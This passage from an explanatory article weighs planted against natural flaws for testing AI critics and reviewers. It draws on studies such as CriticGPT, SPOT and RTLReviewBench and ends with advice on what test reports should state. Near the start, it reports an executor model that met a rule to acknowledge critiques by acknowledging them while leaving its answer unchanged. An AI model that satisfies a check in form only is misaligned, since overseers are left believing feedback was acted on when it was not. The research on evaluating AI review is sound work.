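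Yang and colleagues first tried to make the executor give critiques more weight by requiring it to acknowledge each one. The share of useful critiques that changed the answer instead fell from 33.6% to 17.5%, and the share of problems solved fell to 82.5%. The executor could satisfy the rule by acknowledging a critique without changing its answer.

Next, the researchers placed the reviewer's guidance directly in the executor's working context. This version solved 86.3% of the problems, and 22.7% of useful critiques changed the answer. The researchers take this as a sign that critiques have more effect when the executor sees them more directly. The evidence for this explanation is mixed, because this version solved more problems than the original pipeline, but useful critiques changed the answer more often in the original than in either variant.

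In a smaller test with Google's Gemma 3 27B, the pipeline's reviewer was again more precise (88.1%, against 72.2% in the discussion), but useful critiques again changed the answer less often (9.2% of the time, against 74.2%). The overall ranking of the arrangements was different with this model, however, so acting on more critiques doesn't by itself determine which arrangement solves the most problems.

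## What do planted flaws say about the reliability of AI review?

So far, the question has mostly been which arrangement catches more of a known set of flaws. A council that wants to rely on AI review also needs to know how many flaws it will miss in unaltered memos. A critic that catches 90% of planted flaws will catch 90% of natural ones only if the two are about equally hard to find, and there are several reasons to doubt this.

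### Planted flaws can be easier or harder than natural ones

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to review code written by ChatGPT, and tested critics on both planted and natural bugs. Paid contractors planted subtle bugs in ChatGPT's code, with instructions to check that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. The natural bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes, which a human rater had already pointed out.

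The planted bugs were more severe and harder for people to find than the natural ones. This is to be expected, because a person had already caught every natural bug. Most sets of natural flaws have this bias, since they can't include flaws that nobody has found.

Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs. They still preferred them on natural bugs, but only 63% of the time, so the planted bugs made CriticGPT's advantage look larger.

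The researchers also tested teams, in which a contractor edited CriticGPT's critique. On the natural bugs, the teams' reviews were about as complete as CriticGPT's and more complete than those by people working alone. The teams reported fewer invented or trivial problems than CriticGPT, but more than people working alone.

Planted flaws can also be too easy. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked 12 models to review short pieces of code that describe computer chips. Forty-two of the designs had a correct version, a version with a natural bug made by a language model, and a version with a bug planted by a program that changed a single operator. The models missed 28 of 504 natural bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). They wrongly rejected the correct versions about equally often in the two tests (22% and 21%), so a lower threshold for flagging doesn't explain the difference. However,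 each set of 504 reviews covers only 42 designs, so a single bug that fooled every model would account for 12 of the 28 misses.

Two other comparisons had opposite results. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of models that check references, reports that GPT-5.1 caught 85% of the references that researchers had altered but 66% of the fake ones that a language model had generated. In *DataTrace* (2026), which covers faults in data-processing systems, GPT-5 identified the cause of 43% of the planted faults and 70% of the natural ones.

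A detection rate on planted flaws therefore can't simply be adjusted up or down to predict the rate on natural ones. A comparison between critics may still hold, as with the seeded errors discussed at the start. In *DataTrace*, GPT-5 ranked first, GPT-5 mini second and GPT-4o mini last on both planted and natural flaws. Three newer models also kept their order in a second test with 40 natural incidents. This is modest support, because three models would fall in the same order by chance one time in six.

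Rankings of critics on planted flaws don't always hold for natural ones. One version of CriticGPT was better than ChatGPT at catching planted bugs, but its reviews of natural bugs could be less complete. McAleese and colleagues found that it had learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare in the planted set, which made up most of its training. ChatGPT had also received more training overall, and CriticGPT did better on natural bugs too when compared with a version of ChatGPT trained about as much. A ranking is least likely to hold when a developer has tuned one of the critics on the same sort of planted flaws used to test it.

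### A realistic flaw in an unrealistic mix

People often can't tell a planted bug from a natural one. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), 11 programmers labelled bugs as real or synthetic and were right 55% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports a similar result for judges with more than five years of Python experience.

But a set of flaws can be unrealistic even if each one looks real. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that human judges took 164 of 196 model-written submissions for real students' work and rated the models' errors as more plausible than the students'. However, about two-thirds of the models' errors were of two kinds, wrong conditions and wrong boundaries, while the students' errors were messier and more varied. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found that language models' errors in mathematics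 were also more alike than people's.

The mix of planted flaws matters because a critic's overall catch rate is an average across flaw types. A critic that catches 95% of contradictions and 30% of missing exceptions will score 82% on a test with four contradictions for every missing exception, and 43% if the proportions are reversed. Reporting a separate rate for each type solves much of this problem, because readers can then weight the rates to fit their own documents.

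Researchers can also check the mix of planted flaws against natural errors. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes a program that inserts mistakes into worked multiplications. When run repeatedly, the program reproduced nearly all of the exact mistakes a model had made on its own in 100 flawed solutions. A researcher couldn't expect exact matches in policy memos, but could collect the corrections a housing office has issued over the past few years and check whether each one has a counterpart among the planted flaws.

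### Familiar authors and familiar texts

A critic may do unusually well on flaws written by its own model family. The detection rates described earlier are mixed, but Tu and colleagues also report that models often had higher precision on errors they had planted themselves. A researcher can allow for this by having models from several developers plant the flaws and reporting a detection rate for every pairing of planting model and critic.

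Leakage is harder to rule out. Once a test set is public, developers may train later models on its texts and answers, deliberately or not. Training on planted errors can greatly raise a model's detection rate even if it hasn't seen the test papers, as in the Qwen3-8B results. Even without the answers, a model that has memorized the original paper might detect that a passage has changed. The harmless edits described earlier help expose this, because such a model should flag them too.

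Leakage doesn't always matter much. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) tested models on real software projects from before and after the models' training data ended, and found that their code passed about equally often on both. But those models were writing code, and recalling an answer key could help a reviewer much more. The safest test uses unpublished texts, and a program can generate a new set of Liu's credit memos for every test.

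### Errors that authors made themselves

The most direct way to answer these objections is to test critics on real errors. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, introduced SPOT, a set of 83 scientific papers with 91 errors serious enough to require a correction or retraction. They took the papers from a collection of withdrawn manuscripts and from PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published papers. They kept an error only if the paper's authors had acknowledged it.

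The best of ten models, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, with a precision of 6.1%. An editor would have read about 16 findings for each one that matched a listed error. Son and colleagues counted every other finding as false. They considered it highly unlikely that many were real, but a published paper could easily contain errors that nobody had reported.

SPOT also shows that repeated review catches more natural errors. By a slightly different measure, one run of o3 found 18.4% of the errors and four runs together found 37.8%. If the runs were independent and every error were equally likely to be caught, four runs would have found about 56%.

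These models are now old. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested newer systems on 29 SPOT errors in the equations and proofs of mathematics and computer science papers. One call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%), and Google's tool found 26 (89.7%). The tool splits a paper into segments, gives the harder ones more computing time and then combines the reports.

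The 21% and 90% results, a year apart, aren't directly comparable. The 21.1% that Jayaram and colleagues give for comparison covers all of SPOT, including duplicated images, which o3 never detected. On equations and proofs, four runs of o3 had already found 62.6%. Jayaram and colleagues acknowledge that their newer test also used a more lenient matcher. Son and colleagues had chosen papers from 2024 onwards to keep them out of the training data of the models of the time, but a 2026 model may have been trained on both the papers and their retraction notices. The gap between the tool and the single call is more informative, though the two had very different budgets and the comparison leaves out false complaints.

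Selch, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *PRISMM-Bench*, collected a different kind of natural flaw, inconsistencies between two parts of a paper, such as a figure and the text describing it. They searched reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, for complaints about such inconsistencies. After checking the complaints by hand, they had 384 inconsistencies in 353 papers. They argue that artificial inconsistencies are often too obvious to represent real ones.

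The test used natural flaws, but the 21 models' scores of 27.8% to 53.9% don't measure how often they would detect such flaws in a review. The main task stated that an inconsistency existed and asked the model to choose the right description from four options, so guessing would score 25%. In an early version, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose correctly 57.6% of the time without seeing any of the paper, because the wording of the options gave the answer away. Rewriting the options in a uniform format reduced this to 34.0%.

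Sets of natural flaws also reflect their makers' choices. Duplicated images initially dominated SPOT, so Son and colleagues removed some of them. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024), which introduced ReaLMistake, argues that artificial mistakes can't test error detection in realistic settings, but its own natural mistakes came from tasks designed so that models would often get them wrong. The two kinds of test therefore work best together. Natural flaws show whether a result holds outside the laboratory, while planted ones allow matched controls and can include flaws that human readers tend to miss.

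### What deployed reviewers show

Google's tool has also reviewed more than 4,700 submissions to the computer science conferences STOC and ICML. It gave its reports only to the authors, before the deadline. In a survey with 857 responses, 12% of the STOC authors and 35% of the ICML authors said it had found a theoretical error that took them more than an hour to fix. These were natural flaws that would probably have reached the conferences' reviewers, so the tool was useful to some authors.

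The survey can't show how reliable the tool is. Authors who had benefited may have been more likely to respond, and only 56% of the STOC authors and 65% of the ICML authors described the feedback as mostly or entirely factual. Like the user votes that Nguyen and colleagues collected, the answers show which complaints authors accepted but not which flaws the tool missed.

McAleese and colleagues looked for undiscovered flaws more directly. They ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a human rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases lowered the rating substantially because of the problem. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers by that much. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised, and its critique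 may have swayed the second rater. Still, CriticGPT found flaws that the first rater had missed.

### Long documents with few flaws

Test documents are often shorter than real ones and contain more flaws. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) gave five models 100 small code changes with planted bugs and 50 changes from real projects. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best on both sets, but its F1 was 0.847 on the planted bugs and only 0.066 on the changes from real projects.

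The median planted change was 5 lines long, and the median real one was 117. Kumar and colleagues consider length the main cause. But nearly all the short changes were planted and all the longest were real, so the effect of length can't be separated from that of the kind of bug.

The labels probably explain part of the drop too. For the real changes, a program marked every passage the developers had edited as the location of a bug, even though some edits were formatting or unrelated tidying. On a separate benchmark of 50 real changes labeled by people, the same model had an F1 of 0.364, which is still far below 0.847 but more than five times its score with automatic labels. One of the researchers also works for a company that sells code review. And the paper reports that merging two models' findings lowered detection, which can't happen if the merged list keeps every finding, so at least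 some of the scoring is doubtful.

A researcher can meet this objection by planting one flaw in each long document, as Xi and colleagues did, and by including documents with no planted flaw. A critic then has to search as much text as it would in practice, and the false-alarm rate on the documents without planted flaws lets readers estimate precision when flaws are rare.

### What a perfect score allows

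Suppose a critic catches all 100 planted flaws in a test. Its true miss rate could still be above zero, because a critic that misses few flaws will sometimes get through 100 without missing any. If its miss rate is *m* and the flaws are independent, the chance of no misses is

(1 − *m*)¹⁰⁰.

A critic that misses 1% of flaws has a 37% chance of catching all 100 in a test, and one that misses about 3% has a 5% chance. A perfect score therefore rules out only miss rates above about 3%, with 95% confidence. In general, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of flaws tested, so showing that a critic misses fewer than 1% takes about 300 flaws with no misses.

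The limit is higher if flaws share documents. For example, if 20 memos contain five flaws each and the results within a memo have a correlation of 0.2, the 100 flaws are equivalent to about 56 independent ones by the earlier formula. The limit then rises to about 5%.

Gemini 3.8 Flash missed none of the 114 buggy designs in Mahmud's test, though its miss rate on similar bugs could still be as high as 2.6%. It also rejected 15 of the 114 correct designs, so it may have done well partly because it flags designs readily.

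The limit applies only to flaws like those in the test. A perfect score on changed operators would not give the same assurance about the natural bugs in Mahmud's study, which models missed three times as often. Results on accidental flaws also don't apply to flaws that an author deliberately hides, since the author can choose the kinds that reviewers tend to miss.

### When every critic approves

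Approval from three critics should reassure a council less if the critics tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose 20% of memos have a serious flaw, each critic misses 30% of those flaws, and no critic raises false alarms. The table gives the chance that a memo has a serious flaw after every critic approves it. In the last column, 20% of the flaws are invisible to all critics, and the critics miss the rest independently.

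| Critics that approve the memo | Independent misses | Mostly shared misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 4.8% |
| 10 | almost 0% | 4.8% |

The second and third approvals reduce the risk by a factor of ten if critics miss flaws independently, but by less than a third if they tend to miss the same flaws. In that case, adding more critics hardly helps.

Leading models share many errors, as the panels of judges described earlier showed, and repeated runs of one model can share even more. Mahmud asked each of three models for five verdicts on each design, and a model's five verdicts were all the same on 93% to 94% of the designs. But how many errors models share varies with the task. In the test by Kumar and colleagues, no model found anything in 19 of the 150 code changes. In Mahmud's, all 12 models misjudged only one design, because its specification did not match its reference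 solution.

### What a test report should state

A reader can judge a claim about an AI reviewer only if the report gives enough detail about the test:

- **The flaws.** Who or what planted them, how many there were of each type, and whether the researchers removed any for being too easy or too hard.
- **The check on the flaws.** Who confirmed that each one was real. Six of Mahmud's original 120 buggy designs turned out to work correctly, and they accounted for half of all the apparent misses.
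- **The documents.** Their length, the number of flaws in each, the number of clean ones, and whether any were public before the critic's training ended.
- **The critic.** The exact model, prompt and tools, the number of calls and tokens, and how the researchers treated failed calls.
- **The matcher.** What counts as a detection, and how often people agree with the matcher. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the buggy designs in Mahmud's test but correctly explained the bug in only 41%.
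- **The results.** Raw counts for each type of flaw, false alarms on clean documents, the treatment of unmatched findings, and intervals that take account of flaws sharing a document.
- **The shared misses.** Which flaws every critic missed, if there was more than one critic.
- **The link to natural flaws.** Results on real errors from similar documents, or a plain statement that there are none.

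For the housing office, an invented summary might read:

One call to model A caught 138 of 150 planted flaws in 30 two-page memos. It caught only 21 of the 30 missing exceptions but all 30 contradictions, though its true miss rate for contradictions could still be as high as about 10%. Two readers judged its complaints about 6 of the 30 clean memos to be false. The memos were new and unpublished. A model from another developer planted the flaws, and two people confirmed each one. The test did not include natural flaws or longer documents.
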